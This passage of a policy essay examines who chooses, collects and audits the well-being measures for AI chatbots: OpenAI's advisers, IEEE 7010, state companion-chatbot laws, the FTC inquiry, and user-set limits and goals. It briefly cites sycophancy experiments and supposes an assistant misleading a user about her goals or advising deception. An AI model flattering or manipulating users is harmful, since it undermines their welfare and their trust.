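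In January 2026, the council's members unanimously opposed OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Decoder. They argued that it could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them that it planned to go ahead.

Two months later OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) mentions pushback from staff, investors and advisers. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive, and that the feature would have added little to OpenAI's business. The advisers got the result they wanted, but this doesn't show that they could have stopped a profitable feature.

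Experts have a more concrete role in MentalHealthBench, a set of tests that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released in September 2026. Because the benchmark is open, outsiders can examine and criticize it, but OpenAI still decides what to do about a low score.

Companies have also asked the public about the rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It later added one of them, on accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution that Claude actually used. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about its Model Spec and made some changes where respondents disagreed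 with it. In both cases, the company chose which suggestions to adopt.

In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard for developers. Under it, developers should identify everyone their system affects, consult them, build a dashboard of well-being indicators, collect data over time and improve the system in response. The indicators cover twelve areas, including life satisfaction, health, work and community. The process is close to what Thoma wants, except that the developer runs all of it and the standard sets no failing score.

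Some legal scholars want companies to owe users a duty of loyalty, much as lawyers owe one to their clients. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law in 2021. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. If the duty is to serve a user's best interests, a judge also has to decide what those are. But judges may be better at recognizing disloyalty than at defining welfare. If a company's own tests showed that a version of its assistant harmed users, and the company kept it because it increased visits, a court could find the company disloyal without choosing between hedonism and an objective-list theory of welfare.

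New York and California already regulate companion chatbots, which they define broadly enough to cover more than romantic apps. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

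From July 2027, companies covered by California's law must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but each company can choose its method. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress, so the reports alone won't show whether users are safer. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits that was in an earlier draft of the bill.

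The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has asked about measurement more directly. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* notes that the FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025, a month before OpenAI announced its council. The FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and monitor their chatbots' negative effects, and how they make money from engagement. Such an inquiry can give a regulator information that users will never see, but it doesn't set a standard.

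The table shows who holds each power under these arrangements. "Settings" includes the opt-in well-being mode that *Position* proposes.

| Arrangement | Chooses the measure | Collects the data | Can audit | Can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's council | OpenAI, with advice | OpenAI | No outsider by right | OpenAI |
| Settings | User, from the company's menu | Company | No outsider, unless the company agrees | User, for her own account |
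| Public input | Company, after a survey | Company and its partners | Outsiders, if it publishes the answers | Company |
| IEEE 7010 | Company, after consultation | Company | Anyone the company invites | Company |
| Duty of loyalty (proposed) | Judges, case by case | Both sides in a lawsuit | Courts | Courts |
| New York's law | Legislature, for a few harms | Company | Attorney general | Courts, if the attorney general sues |
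| California's law | Legislature, then the company for details | Company | State office, from yearly reports | Courts, if an injured user sues |
| FTC inquiry | Company | Company, then the FTC | FTC | FTC or courts, in a separate case |

The company collects the data in every case except under the duty of loyalty, so everyone else depends on what it decides to record. Outsiders can partly get around this by testing the product themselves. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that promised safeguards weren't working. But such tests show how the assistant behaves and can't measure what happens to its users.

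AI companies could give auditors better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes letting four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI could let outside assessors examine its data on users' welfare under similar rules, and a law could require it to.

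### Can users bind themselves?

Letting users set the measure may seem naive, because they may prefer what is bad for them and the assistant may influence what they prefer. In the sycophancy experiments, people preferred the assistant that made them less willing to repair a relationship. In a 28-day trial, emotional support from a chatbot changed whom people wanted to confide in. If Ruth chooses the measure at ten in the evening, she may choose reassurance, and the assistant may have taught her to want it.

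This is a strong objection to letting her decide at that moment, but a weaker one if she decides in advance, as with the limit she might set on a Sunday, and can revise her decision later. There is some evidence that people want to do this and benefit from it. In a study published in 2022, Hunt Allcott and two colleagues gave American smartphone users a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Access to the tool reduced use of the targeted apps by about 16%, even though nobody paid them to use the tool.

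OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026), a Japanese announcement of its "Trusted Contact" feature, says adult users can choose a friend, relative or carer as their contact in advance. OpenAI may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm, but the company, rather than the user, decides what counts as serious.

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, describes two settings for teenagers. During Study Hours, which a teenager or parent chooses, ChatGPT guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. During Quiet Hours, which parents set, ChatGPT is unavailable. Elgan complains that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot safer but doesn't do so for adults. One reply is that adults shouldn't have a parent's restrictions imposed on them. That is a good reason not to force Quiet Hours on Ruth, but also a reason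 to let her set them for herself.

Ruth would also need a way to lift her limit, and British gambling rules offer a useful model. Customers can lower an online deposit limit immediately but must wait at least 24 hours to raise it. Ruth could still get around her limit by opening another chatbot. Gamblers can block themselves from every licensed gambling site in Great Britain through one scheme, GAMSTOP, but a similar scheme for assistants would require companies to share sensitive information.

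Ruth could commit to a measure as well as a limit. When she opens an account, the company could ask what would make the assistant worth using in three months' time. She might say that she wants to see her friends every week and to know where she stands with anyone she is dating. If the company records users' answers before randomly assigning them to two versions of the assistant, neither version can influence the goals it will be judged on. The company can then compare how many people in each group met their own goals. Ruth could change her goals every three months, but a change would apply only to the next period, so nobody could make a failure count as a success by rewriting the goal afterwards.

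Even if each user sets her own goals, the company would keep some control because it would write the question and the examples. An assistant could also persuade Ruth that she had met a vague goal when she hadn't. Many people would skip the question and get the company's defaults. Outsiders should therefore have a say in the defaults and the wording.

Ruth's authority also covers only her own life. Every evening she copies the man's messages into the assistant without his consent. If the assistant advises her to deceive him, he has grounds to complain even if she has met all her goals.
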